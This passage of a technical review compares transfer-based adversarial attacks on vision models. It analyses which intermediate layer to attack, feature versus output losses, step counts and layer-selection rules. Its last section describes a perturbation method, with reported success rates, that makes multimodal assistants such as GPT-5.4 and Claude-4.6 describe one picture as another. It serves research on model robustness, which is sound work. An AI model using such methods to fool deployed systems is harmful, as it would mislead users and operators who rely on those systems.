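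Normalisation is a weaker explanation. Before a network processes a picture, it subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation. The coarse-grained classifiers use 0.5 for both, while the ImageNet and fine-grained classifiers use values computed from ImageNet. But the target rescales the picture and the perturbation by the same factor, so their relative size doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomly varying the normalisation while training the attack. Averaged over the four surrogates, this lowered accuracy by a further 7.2 points on fine-grained targets, which already share ImageNet's normalisation, and by only 2.7 points on coarse-grained ones. If mismatched normalisation were the main obstacle, the coarse-grained targets should have shown the larger drop.

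Pretraining could also matter. Developers usually build fine-grained classifiers on networks pretrained on ImageNet, but often train CIFAR classifiers from scratch. A fine-grained classifier may therefore retain middle-layer features from ImageNet that a CIFAR classifier trained from scratch lacks.

An experimenter could separate these causes by training one architecture from scratch, with one normalisation, on ImageNet and the bird pictures, each at 32 and 224 pixels, and running the same sweep on ResNet-152 against all four targets. Size would be the cause if the best layer moved toward the input for both datasets at 32 pixels, and domain would be the cause if it moved for birds at both sizes. Repeating the bird experiments with pretrained targets would show how much inherited features matter. Zhang and colleagues could also learn something from their existing results by plotting STL-10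 and CIFAR-10 separately.

### One encoder, several tasks

All the targets so far are classifiers. Testing whether the best layer depends on the task requires running one attack at many depths against several tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* does this most completely, attacking each of the 12 layers of a small DINOv2 encoder, a pretrained network that turns a picture into features. Developers add a small output layer, or head, to the encoder for each task. Here the encoder stayed frozen while one head was trained to classify PASCAL VOC pictures and another to segment them.

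DINOv2 cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus a class token that summarises the picture. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens at one layer, much as Zhang and colleagues do, but computes a new perturbation for every picture. All perturbations had a root mean square size of about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

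| Attacked layer | Class token: accuracy | Class token: mIoU | Patch tokens: accuracy | Patch tokens: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| 1 | 64.5% | 51.5 | 49.9% | 38.8 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 41.0 | 56.6% | 45.4 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.5 | 18.7% | 21.3 |
| 4 | 32.2% | 34.0 | 43.4% | 42.9 |
| 5 | 89.8% | 64.3 | 72.6% | 50.1 |
| 6 | 91.1% | 63.9 | 60.7% | 42.6 |
| 7 | 82.4% | 61.2 | 38.5% | 32.5 |
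| 8 | 64.1% | 44.0 | 9.8% | 27.3 |
| 9 | 38.5% | 27.6 | 5.8% | 22.4 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 25.2 | 6.3% | 23.1 |
| 11 | 6.2% | 22.1 | 2.0% | 14.1 |
| 12 | 7.5% | 19.1 | 0.1% | 11.5 |

The best layer to attack was almost the same whatever the target's task. The last two layers were the best to attack for both classification and segmentation, and layers 5 and 6 were among the worst. Ranking all 12 layers by damage gave nearly the same order for both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the class token and 0.92 for the patch tokens (1 would mean an identical order).

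This result fits the argument for attacking the deepest shared layer, but the setting made it likely. Both heads read the tokens that leave layer 12, and the attacker has the exact encoder that the target uses, so the two tasks share every layer the attacker could choose. Attacks on the class token at layer 6 had faded by the end of the encoder, where the perturbed token had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the clean one, compared with 0.1 for attacks at layer 3. A disturbance that fades before layer 12 can't hurt either head, but it is still an open question why attacks on the middle layers work so poorly.

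The shared encoder also lets an attack on one task's output harm another task. An attack on the classification loss cut segmentation mIoU to 19.8 because the model gave areas the wrong class, though their predicted outlines often survived. An attack on the segmentation loss left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

Fine-tuning changes which layers the target model shares with the pretrained encoder. Under an attack on DINOv2's last-layer features, a classifier's accuracy was 0.2% when the encoder was frozen, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. With MAE, the figures were 6.2%, 15.6% and 87.3%. The attack's failure after full fine-tuning fits Ban and Dong's finding that fine-tuning changes late layers most.

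However, Zheng and colleagues compared the features of pretrained networks with those of their fine-tuned copies and found them more alike for adversarial images than for clean ones. This suggests that fine-tuned models keep the weaknesses that Zheng and colleagues' attack exploits. Nobody has yet repeated the 12-layer sweep on several tasks after full fine-tuning, when the best depth is more likely to differ between tasks.

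### Which part of a layer

The target's task may affect what the attacker should disrupt within a layer more than how deep that layer should be. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* compares two losses applied near the end of a transformer. One changes the attention map, the weights that set how much each patch draws on the others. The other moves the embedding, the encoder's summary of the picture, away from its clean value.

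| Task and measure | No attack | Attack on attention | Attack on embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, success rate (ε = 2) | | 86.40% | 97.90% |
| Finding a picture's caption, success rate (ε = 2) | | 74.80% | 97.36% |
| Captioning, CIDEr score (ε = 8) | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Segmentation, mIoU (ε = 8) | 45.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Depth estimation, error (ε = 8) | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

A stronger attack produces a higher success rate on the first two tasks, a higher error on depth estimation, and a lower CIDEr score on captioning, since CIDEr measures how closely a generated caption matches human ones. Attacking the embedding worked better for tasks that depend on the picture's overall meaning, and attacking attention worked better for tasks that depend on where things are.

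The rows differ in encoder as well as task. However, both patterns appear with versions of CLIP, where attacking the embedding worked better for finding captions and attacking attention worked better for writing them. The attention loss always used the last layer because earlier layers had done slightly worse in preliminary tests. The small difference is some evidence that depth matters little here, but the paper gives no figures for it.

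Changing the encoder weakened the attack far more than changing the task did. The embedding attack on CLIP stopped it from ranking the correct caption first for 99% of Flickr30K pictures. The same attack succeeded about 3% of the time against ALBEF and 6% against TCL, which also match pictures with text but have their own encoders.

A stronger attack can transfer between encoders. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP encoders to attack more than 20 models for segmentation, detection, captioning and visual question answering. Some of these models had encoders with a different architecture from the surrogate's. The attack lowers the cosine similarity of every patch's features at all layers at once, with ε = 8 and 250 steps. One perturbation seriously damaged models for all four tasks, but the main experiments attack every layer, so they can't show which depth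 suits which task.

### When the networks share no weights

There is little evidence across tasks for separately trained networks, and it does not fit a rule that the best layer gets shallower as the surrogate's and target's tasks become less alike. *FSPGD* reports that middle encoder layers transfer best from one segmentation model to another, although the rule would favour a deep layer because both models do the same task. Lu and colleagues also found that middle layers of a VGG-16 classifier worked best against detectors and segmentation models, which do different tasks from the classifier.

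The closest to a direct test is a small comparison by Jia and colleagues, which included two of the ResNet-152 blocks that Zhang and colleagues name. Its results contradicted the rule: Conv3_8 worked better against ImageNet classifiers, and Conv5_3 worked better against detectors. Zhang and colleagues found Conv5_3 better against ImageNet classifiers. Both studies used the same surrogate and attacked the same kind of classifier, so the target's task can't explain their different ImageNet results. They used different losses and different methods of searching for the perturbation, and either difference could have changed which layer was best.

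## How much depth matters beside the loss and the number of steps

Papers that recommend attacking a particular layer usually compare their attack with older ones that target the output. If the new attack does more damage, the layer may not be the reason, because the attacks often differ in other ways. One may take more steps than the others, use a different loss, or train a generator on a million photos while the others work on one picture at a time.

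### Equal steps for output-loss attacks

Lu and colleagues compared dispersion reduction with four output-loss attacks on five detectors. PGD takes repeated gradient steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. DIM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing the gradient, which helps keep the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. TI-DIM smooths the gradient as well, which is roughly equivalent to averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image.

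They ran these four attacks first with the short settings common in earlier work (20 steps of size 1, or 1.6 for TI-DIM), then with the settings they used for dispersion reduction (100 steps of size 4). At ε = 16, a pixel needs 16 steps of size 1 to reach its limit but only four of size 4, so the longer attack can use most of its steps to revise earlier changes.

With VGG-16 as surrogate, the output-loss attack MI-FGSM cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO to 7.8 with 20 small steps and to 4.4 with 100 larger ones. Dispersion reduction cut it to 2.5. Taking more and larger steps accounts for 3.4 of the 5.3 points between 20-step MI-FGSM and dispersion reduction.

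The same is true more widely. The table gives the mean mAP for each setting over 30 results, from three surrogates, five detectors and two datasets (COCO and VOC). Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | 20 small steps | 100 larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | | 12.8 |

Lu and colleagues report a mean of 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of the output-loss attacks, but this figure pools the two settings. With equal steps, dispersion reduction leads by about 2 points instead of 3.9. That is less than the 6-point gap between PGD and TI-DIM, which both attack the output. Lu and colleagues claim in their introduction that mAP is 52% lower under their attack than under the best rival. By their own averages for COCO and VOC, it is 23% lower, or 13% lower with equal steps.

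Dispersion reduction kept more of its lead over DIM in segmentation. It left a mean mIoU of 20.0, compared with 25.9 for DIM when the two settings are pooled and 23.3 with equal steps.

The results on ImageNet photos show the damage from output-loss attacks more clearly, because each detector's score on the clean photos is 100 by definition. With 100 steps, DIM and TI-DIM both reduced the mean mAP to about 9.5, and dispersion reduction reduced it to 7.4. Attacking a classifier's output therefore removed more than 90% of the score of models that do a different task. These attacks transferred much better than the tradeoff between generality and strength would suggest, probably because a pixel change can reach the classifier's output only through its early layers, so the attack also disturbs features that detectors use.

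The number of steps doesn't explain all of dispersion reduction's lead, though. When Lu and colleagues ran the attacks on four detectors for 20, 100 and 500 steps, dispersion reduction did more damage after 20 steps than any output-loss attack did after 500.

But they left YOLOv3 out of this test, and all five cases in which an output-loss attack won were on YOLOv3. With 100 steps, its mean mAP was 32.3 after dispersion reduction and 30.2 after TI-DIM. On the other four detectors, dispersion reduction was clearly better, with a mean mAP of 7.9 against 10.8 for TI-DIM. YOLOv3 is the only one of the five built on the DarkNet-53 network, so the feature attack may depend more on the target's architecture, but one detector is too little evidence to say.

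The number of steps also confounds the comparison on Google's cloud services, where the output-loss attacks used only the short setting and dispersion reduction used the Adam optimiser. With VGG-16 as surrogate, accuracy on explicit content fell to 57% under DIM and 35% under dispersion reduction, and the share of words read correctly fell to 16% and 4% respectively. These gaps are large, but longer runs of the output-loss attacks would probably have narrowed them, as they did on the detectors.

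### What a bad layer costs

Depth still matters. Dispersion reduction's 2-point lead comes from attacks on a layer that Lu and colleagues had already picked as a good one. In the earlier comparison by Jia and colleagues, attacking the worst of three layers instead of the best left a detector's mAP 8.5 to 18.8 points higher, depending on the surrogate and the detector.

The two studies used different photos and different optimisers, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, choosing a bad layer weakens dispersion reduction by several times its lead over attacks on the output. An attacker who used it at the wrong depth would probably have done better to attack the output.

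### Six attacks on the same surrogates

Dispersion reduction is best suited to attacking detectors, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, along with two other feature attacks and three output-loss attacks. The other feature attacks were self-supervised perturbation (SSP), which pushes features away from their clean values, and the Beyond ImageNet Attack, which trains a generator with a feature loss. One of the output-loss attacks, CDA, trains a generator of the same design with an output loss. The remaining four attacks, including dispersion reduction and SSP, run 100 steps of size 4 on each image.

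The table gives the mean accuracy of nine fine-grained classifiers at ε = 10. Without an attack it was 90.85%.

| Attack | Loss on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Output | 84.30% | 84.40% | 79.81% | 84.06% |
| DIM | Output | 71.49% | 72.02% | 64.96% | 68.06% |
| Dispersion reduction | Features | 86.25% | 85.74% | 83.25% | 80.84% |
| SSP | Features | 66.49% | 67.65% | 66.51% | 48.65% |
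| CDA | Output | 69.94% | 63.64% | 57.36% | 61.91% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack | Features | 51.07% | 58.71% | 47.08% | 29.23% |

Dispersion reduction did less damage than DIM with every surrogate, and less than plain PGD with three of the four. Lu and colleagues found the opposite on detectors. The smaller budget may have contributed, but dispersion reduction was also weak on the surrogates themselves. DenseNet-169 classified 24.0% of ImageNet photos correctly after dispersion reduction, compared with 5.0% after PGD.

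So the attack was already weak before transfer. This fits the objection to Lu and colleagues' logit argument, that lower scores hurt a detector more than a classifier.

SSP also attacks features and takes 100 steps, yet with DenseNet-169 it left accuracy 32 points lower than dispersion reduction did. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from the loss and how much from the layer, because Zhang and colleagues name the layers they used for their own attack (the end of the second dense block in DenseNet-169) but not those for SSP or dispersion reduction. They couldn't have taken a DenseNet layer from Lu and colleagues, who recommended layers only for VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152.

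The fall from 80.84% to 29.23% can't be attributed to the choice of layer alone, because the loss and the data also changed. The Beyond ImageNet Attack learned from about 1.2 million photos, while dispersion reduction used only the image it was perturbing.

The comparison with CDA is much fairer, because both attacks use the same generator design. With DenseNet-169, moving the loss from the output to the features lowered the accuracy of fine-grained classifiers from 61.91% to 29.23%. On the six ImageNet classifiers other than the surrogate, the same change lowered mean accuracy only from 14.4% to 13.0%. With VGG-16, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on fine-grained targets and 9 on ImageNet.

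A feature loss thus helped much more when the target had learned other classes from other photos, as the argument from shared features predicts. The form of the loss may matter here, since CDA uses a type of cross-entropy and the Beyond ImageNet Attack uses cosine similarity. The advantage is also less consistent on coarse-grained targets, where the feature loss did better by 1 to 14 points with three surrogates but worse by 1.6 points with DenseNet-169.

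The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the layer, the loss or the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues' generator lowered one bird classifier's accuracy to 52.99% when trained on VGG-16 alone, 29.29% when trained on DenseNet-169 alone, and 29.15% when trained on all four surrogates together. On cars and aircraft, training on DenseNet-169 alone lowered accuracy more than training on all four, so the apparent benefit of combining surrogates may come mostly from including a good one.

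### Choosing what to disturb within a layer

Several attacks keep the same layer and change which of its features they disturb. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to places in the picture where the features respond strongly. At each position of the feature map, they averaged the activations over all channels, took the absolute value, and multiplied the features there by the result before computing the cosine similarity.

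With the layer unchanged, this weighting lowered accuracy on fine-grained targets by a further 5 to 16 points, depending on the surrogate. With DenseNet-169, accuracy fell from 29.23% to 20.75%. On coarse-grained targets, the weighting changed average accuracy by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weighting reduces the influence of channels that respond to the wrong parts of the picture.

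The Feature Importance-aware Attack, or FIA (2021), instead weights features by how much they affect the surrogate's prediction. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their review, the attacker makes several copies of the picture with random parts masked and computes the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to the features at layer l. The average of these gradients gives a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the attack is:

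minimise Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ(x + δ) over δ, subject to the pixel budget

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The attacker lowers the activations of features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and raises those of features with negative weights, which count against it. Averaging over masked copies should favour features that matter whichever parts of the object are visible.

In a hypothetical example, a layer has two features, A and B, and the correct class's score depends only on A. Within the budget, the attacker can either lower A by 3 or raise B by 5. An attacker using a distance loss would raise B because that change is larger, even though it doesn't affect the class score. An attacker using FIA's loss would lower A instead.

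Neuron attribution (NAA, 2022) estimates a feature's importance by adding up its contribution along a path of images that ends at the picture. A gradient measures only how the output would respond to a small change in the feature, whereas NAA can give weight to a feature whose effect has levelled off by the end of the path.

FIA and NAA use the surrogate's classification to pick features, which makes them more precise but could also limit them. A feature that matters little for recognising a dog may still matter for outlining it. The features they pick are therefore good candidates for attacking another classifier, but there is less reason to expect them to be the right ones for a detector or a segmentation model.

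### Combining the steps of an earlier attack

The fitted guide in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* also uses the surrogate's output, since it comes from a regression that predicts the starting attack's loss from the changes in the features. If h_t and L_t are the features and the loss after step t, with t = 0 for the clean image, the guide w is the solution to:

minimise Σ_t ( w · (h_t − h₀) − L_t )² + λ ‖w‖² over w

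The λ term penalizes large weights. When λ is very large, w points in the same direction as Σ_t L_t (h_t − h₀), the sum of the recorded changes, each weighted by its loss.

This simple sum works almost as well as the regression. On CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as surrogate and ε = 0.03 (about 8 out of 255), the regression averaged a 79.55% success rate with the best λ, and the sum averaged 79.38%. The original Intermediate Level Attack, which uses only the last image as its guide, reached 77.49%. Nearly all of the small improvement over the original attack therefore seems to come from combining several steps rather than from fitting the regression carefully.

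On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and the same budget, the average success rate against ten other classifiers was 25.25% for I-FGSM, 56.45% for the Intermediate Level Attack and 60.42% for the combined guide. Switching from an attack on the output to a guided attack on features added about 31 points, and improving the guide added about four. With a larger budget of ε = 0.1, the two guided attacks were nearly equal, at 94.89% and 95.08%, so a large budget can make differences between losses hard to see.

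On its own, I-FGSM transferred better with more steps, but it produced the best guide for the Intermediate Level Attack after about ten. The paper attributes the worse guides from later steps to the images fitting the surrogate too closely.

A stronger starting attack doesn't always make a better guide. MI-FGSM alone succeeded more often than I-FGSM (34.85% against 25.25%), but after the Intermediate Level Attack refined both, the images that began with MI-FGSM did slightly worse (54.36% against 56.45%). Starting from Zhou and colleagues' all-layer attack raised the success rate to 62.93%, a larger gain than the combined guide provided.

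Intermediate-level perturbation decay (2023) avoids a separate guide. It mixes the clean and perturbed features at one layer:

f_l(x) + γ ( f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x) ), with γ between 0 and 1

The later layers process this mixture, and the attacker maximises the usual output loss. Because the mixture shrinks the disturbance, the attacker needs a larger one to get the same effect on the output. If γ is 0.1, a disturbance of length 10 reaches the later layers with length 1. The method thus enlarges the disturbance at a middle layer and uses the rest of the network to set its direction.

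### How sharp the peak is

How well these attacks work depends on the layer as well as the loss. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* compares the original guide with the combined one across the first 13 layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and the blocks of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Both guides worked best at the same layer, so improving the guide made the attack stronger without changing the best depth.

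Both guided attacks beat I-FGSM even at the worst layer, so an attacker who starts from I-FGSM can gain something from a guided attack without finding the best layer. But the gain at a bad layer may be tiny. In Huang and colleagues' sweep of ResNet18's layers, the Intermediate Level Attack beat I-FGSM on DenseNet121 by 18.4 points at the best layer and by only 0.9 at the worst. That 17.5-point difference is much larger than the two to four points that the combined guide added in the other experiments.

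These results may not hold for other starting attacks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, at most layers, refining a momentum attack weakened it, and starting from a one-step attack changed which layer worked best for some targets. The two guides in the later sweeps came from the same kind of starting attack, so they were more likely to agree.

### Ranking under common settings

Comparisons within a single paper usually favour its own method, and the attacks often run with different settings. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this in their 2026 benchmark. For most attacks they used ResNet-50 as surrogate, with ε = 16 and ten steps, and averaged the success rate over 13 models (eight ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate, and five defences). They found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones that were left out of the newer papers' comparisons.

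Many well-known feature attacks did poorly, so attacking a middle layer was no advantage by itself, at least in these settings. The Intermediate Level Attack, the combined guide, FIA and NAA all averaged between about 34% and 41%, close to the 38.3% for MI-FGSM and below the 49.6% for DIM.

Newer feature attacks did much better. Perturbation decay averaged about 63%. Pixel2Feature, which disturbs important features several times and then searches for pixels that reproduce the result, averaged 69%. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack did best in this group, at about 71%. It changes FIA's weights to suppress features that seem specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks are more likely to share.

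Comparing FIA with one of its variants isolates the effect of the weights fairly well. The variant masks the copies of the picture in patches of various sizes but otherwise keeps FIA's approach, and it averaged about 60%, compared with roughly 40% for FIA. That 20-point gain is about as large as the difference between the best and worst layers in many sweeps, so the weights can evidently matter as much as the depth. However, Wang and colleagues compared attacks rather than layers, so some methods may have ranked low because their layer did not suit ResNet-50.

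The best attack that kept an output loss ranked higher still, at 91.2%. It averages the gradients of many randomly transformed copies, so ten steps need far more computation than ten steps of MI-FGSM. Comparing attacks at equal steps is therefore not fully fair either.

The benchmark's ten-step limit probably also hurt the two-stage attacks. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, both guided attacks ran for 100 steps. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), the Intermediate Level Attack fooled Inception-v3 61.20% of the time and the combined guide 64.96%. In the benchmark, which allows larger perturbations, the rates for the same pair of networks were only about 33% and 22%. The experiments also differ in their photos and possibly in the attacked layer, but the tenfold difference in steps could well explain much of the gap.

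## Rules for choosing a layer without access to the target

A layer sweep finds the best layer only after someone has tested every version of the attack on the target. Researchers can do this because they have both the surrogate and the target. A real attacker doesn't have the target, so they must choose a layer using the surrogate or any other available models.

Papers often report an attack's results at its best layer, as though the attacker had known that layer in advance. When Huang and colleagues compared the Intermediate Level Attack with a close variant of DIM on ImageNet, they used the layer that had worked best against the target models. The DIM variant lowered Inception-v4's accuracy to 50.2%, and refining its images with the Intermediate Level Attack at that layer lowered it to 26.7%. The DIM variant had no layer to tune, so part of this gain may come from information that an attacker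 wouldn't have.

Choosing the layer with the best measured result also tends to overstate the attack's strength, because that result is partly due to chance. Suppose attacking any of seven layers reduces the target's true accuracy to 30%. On 100 test images, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the seven would average about 24%. With 10,000 images, it would average about 29.4%. In practice, the layers are tested on the same images, so their errors are positively correlated and the bias is smaller.

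The bias isn't always visible. Lu and colleagues ran their sweep on two detectors and two segmentation models that also appear in their main results, which could have made dispersion reduction look better on those models than on others. But on VOC photos, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, it trailed the best output-loss attack by an average of 1.3 mAP on the two detectors in the sweep and led by an average of 3.4 on the three detectors outside the sweep.

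### The disturbance-peak rule

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the surrogate. Let Δy′_l be the change that the starting attack makes at layer l, and Δy″_l the change after refinement. The rule uses their ratio:

r_l = ‖Δy″_l‖ / ‖Δy′_l‖

A ratio of 2 means that refinement doubled the disturbance at that layer. The procedure is:

1. Run the starting attack on a set of images.
2. Refine the results separately at each candidate layer, which gives one set of refined images per layer.
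3. For each set, compute r_l at every layer of the surrogate and average it over the images.
4. Plot each set's ratios as a curve across the layers.
5. Attack the latest layer whose curve still has a peak.

In an invented network with four layers, refining at layer 2 gives ratios of 1.1, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.1 across the layers. Refining at layer 3 gives 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, and refining at layer 4 gives 1.0 everywhere. The attacker chooses layer 3 because it is the latest layer that produces a peak, even though layer 2 produces a higher one.

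Huang and colleagues justify the rule with their three-factor explanation. A late layer gives a better guide and a flatter boundary, and a peak shows that the attacker can still enlarge the disturbance well beyond what the starting attack achieved. They don't say how high a bump must be to count as a peak, so the attacker must judge the curves by eye.

Their tables allow a test with five starting attacks: the three FGSM variants, DeepFool, which steps toward the surrogate's nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the surrogate's answer. Each attack gives 12 pairs of different CIFAR-10 networks, from four surrogates with three targets each. The loss in the table is the extra accuracy the target keeps because the attacker used the rule's layer instead of the best one.

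| Starting attack | Pairs where the rule gave the best layer | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 9 of 12 | 1.3 points |
| MI-FGSM | 9 of 12 | 1.3 points |
| DeepFool | 9 of 12 | 0.4 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10 of 12 | 7.3 points |
| FGSM | 5 of 12 | 1.3 points |

With I-FGSM, the rule gives index 4 for ResNet18, which was the best layer against all three targets. It also picked the best layer for SENet18 and DenseNet121. For GoogLeNet it gives index 9, when index 3 was best. Attacking index 9 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 34.0%, compared with 32.7% for index 3 and 55.9% for I-FGSM alone. The rule's choice therefore achieved 21.9 of the 23.2 points of extra accuracy loss possible with the best layer. GoogLeNet evidently has good layers at quite different depths.

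The largest loss came with Carlini–Wagner, where DenseNet121 kept 58.3% accuracy when the attack used GoogLeNet's index 9 and 51.0% when it used index 8. All the accuracies for this attack are multiples of 1/96, which suggests Huang and colleagues tested it on only 96 images. If so, the gap is seven images, and some of it could be chance.

The rule did worst with FGSM, although the losses were small. Huang and colleagues chose different layers for this attack, including the final linear layer of ResNet18. All their disturbance graphs use I-FGSM, so readers can't check how the rule led to those choices.

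These results are good, but the test was lenient. Huang and colleagues first noticed that the latest peak usually matched the best layer, then checked the rule on the same four networks. The 12 pairs also cover only four choices of layer, one per surrogate, and ResNet18 and SENet18 have similar designs. A stricter test would choose the layer for a new surrogate, preferably on ImageNet, before attacking any target.

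### The standard-deviation rule

For dispersion reduction, Lu and colleagues suggest the simpler rule of attacking the layer where the standard deviation of the activations falls most. For VGG-16, both this rule and the sweep point to the middle layers.

They show this match for only one surrogate, VGG-16. For Inception-v3 they attacked the last layer of block group A, and for ResNet-152 they attacked conv3-8-3. They chose these layers because middle layers had worked for VGG-16, and they report no standard-deviation curves for either model.

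The layer used in ResNet-152 was a poor choice for at least some targets. In the earlier comparison by Jia and colleagues, attacking a deep layer did more damage to both detectors. This is evidence against choosing a layer by position, but it doesn't test the standard-deviation rule, which might have selected the deep layer if someone had applied it.

The curve's dependence on scale is also a problem for the rule. If two layers have a ReLU between them, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But the standard deviation at the first layer becomes ten times larger, and so does its fall under attack. The rule could then choose a different layer even though the network behaves the same. Dividing the fall by the original standard deviation would solve this. The disturbance-peak rule avoids the problem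 because the scale cancels in its ratio.

### Downstream Transfer Attack

The attacker is better off when the target is a fine-tuned copy of a public network. Zheng and colleagues designed the Downstream Transfer Attack for this case. It searches a pretrained transformer for the layers it can disturb most, then attacks them.

Their score for layer k is the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens:

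s_k = (1/T) Σ_t cos( f_k(x)_t , f_k(x + δ)_t )

Here T is the number of tokens and f_k(x)_t is token t at layer k. A lower score means a larger disturbance. A typical layer has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. Zheng and colleagues compare the tokens one at a time because cosine similarities between very long lists of numbers tend to converge on the same value. In most cases, averaging the per-token similarities worked slightly better than a single comparison of all 151,296 numbers.

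For a transformer with 12 layers, the attack on each picture goes as follows:

1. Add random noise, then take three large steps to lower the score at layer 1. If it falls below 0.25, stop and use this image.
2. Otherwise start again, and attack layers 4 to 12 together for 20 steps.
3. Rank those layers by their scores in the resulting image and keep the four lowest.
4. Start again from fresh noise and attack those four together for 20 steps.

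Attacking layers 4 to 12 separately would take 180 steps. Zheng and colleagues report that the joint attack in the second step gives a similar ranking of the layers, and the full procedure needs at most 43 steps.

At ε = 10 and after full fine-tuning, the attack caused error rates of 94.77% with MAE, 88.13% with DINO and 96.44% with AugReg, averaged over ten datasets. Zheng and colleagues compared it with two attacks at fixed layers, Ban and Dong's at the first layer and one using Naseer and colleagues' loss at layer 8. It beat the better of the two by less than 0.1 points with MAE, 5.7 with DINO and 2.8 with AugReg, but beat the worse by 23, 65 and 62 points, so its main benefit was avoiding a very bad choice.

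These leads don't come from layer choice alone, because the fixed-layer attacks differ in other ways too. Zheng and colleagues also compared strategies using their own loss throughout. Their search did better than any single layer, but attacking all layers did about as well for DINO and AugReg and was clearly worse only for MAE, where the first layer works best. Most of the search's value may therefore come from its first step, which decides whether to stop at layer 1.

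Whether the attacker stops at a given layer depends on the threshold. The attacker never stops at the first layer with a threshold of 0, and nearly always does with a threshold of 1. Average success over the three kinds of pretraining peaked at a threshold of 0.2. Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results, so the Downstream Transfer Attack isn't fully independent of the targets either. They acknowledge that the best threshold may vary, and that an attacker who knows more about the target's task could tune it.

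The score predicts success fairly well but not perfectly. For each of the three transformers, lower scores went with higher error rates in a classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Scores were lowest at layers 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg. Yet for AugReg, attacks on middle layers caused the most errors across the ten datasets. Layers near the output may be easy to disturb but not the best to attack, especially if fine-tuning changes them.

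An attacker might choose a layer by the surrogate's pretraining instead of searching for one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that older models, which learned from labelled photos, are more vulnerable in their middle and deep layers, and newer models, which learned without labels, in their shallow ones. DINO is an exception in their own results, since it learned without labels but was most vulnerable in its middle layers.

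The search also worked on detection and segmentation, though these tests covered only an easy case. It cut a detector's mAP to 35.6, almost the same as Ban and Dong's attack did, and a segmentation model's mIoU to 15.54, about two points lower than theirs. Both models build on MAE, for which the first layer was already known to work well. A detector built on DINO or AugReg would have tested the later steps of the search.

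### Agreement between gradients

Adaptive intermediate layer selection measures which way an attack on a layer would push the pixels, whereas the rules so far measure how much an attack changes the layer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, proposed it in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. The attacker wants the model to describe one picture as if it were another picture chosen in advance.

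The attacker holds five vision encoders: three versions of CLIP, DINOv2, and the encoder of a small multimodal model. The first step is to compute a global gradient g, which shows how to change the pixels so that the final summaries of the two pictures become more alike, averaged over the five encoders. The next is to compute a similar gradient g_n,l for each layer l of each encoder n, using the average of that layer's patch tokens. A layer's score is the cosine similarity of the two:

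S(n, l) = cos( g , g_n,l )

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the global gradient is (1, 1). A layer with gradient (2, 1) scores 0.95, and one with gradient (3, −2) scores 0.20. The second gradient is longer, but following it would do little to bring the final summaries closer together.

Wang and colleagues rank the layers by score and use the first, third and fifth. They skip ranks because neighbouring layers often hold nearly the same features. The attack then matches both the selected layers and the final summaries. They repeat the selection at the start of each of three stages, but always compute the gradients from the clean picture and the original target picture, so the ranking should stay the same unless random cropping changes it.

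The attack was tested with and without the selection on 100 pairs of pictures at ε = 16. Another language model scored how closely the target's caption for the perturbed picture matched its caption for the intended one, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

| Target | With layer selection | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 36% |
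| Gemini-3.1 | 76% | 51% |
| Claude-4.6 | 76% | 60% |
| Average | 81.4% | 62.8% |

Removing the selection lowered the attack's score by 18.6 points on average, compared with 3.8 and 5.2 points for removing each of the other two new components. The drop on GPT-5.4 is much too large to be chance, but the four-point drop on LLaVA could be.

However, Wang and colleagues don't state which intermediate layers, if any, the attack used when layer selection was turned off. If it used none, the experiment shows only that adding intermediate layers helps. They describe no comparison with randomly chosen layers or a fixed set of middle layers, which would test whether gradient agreement is a good way to choose them. They also describe the ranking inconsistently, using gradient agreement in the method section but referring to the similarity between the features of the clean and target pictures when they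 discuss the ablation.

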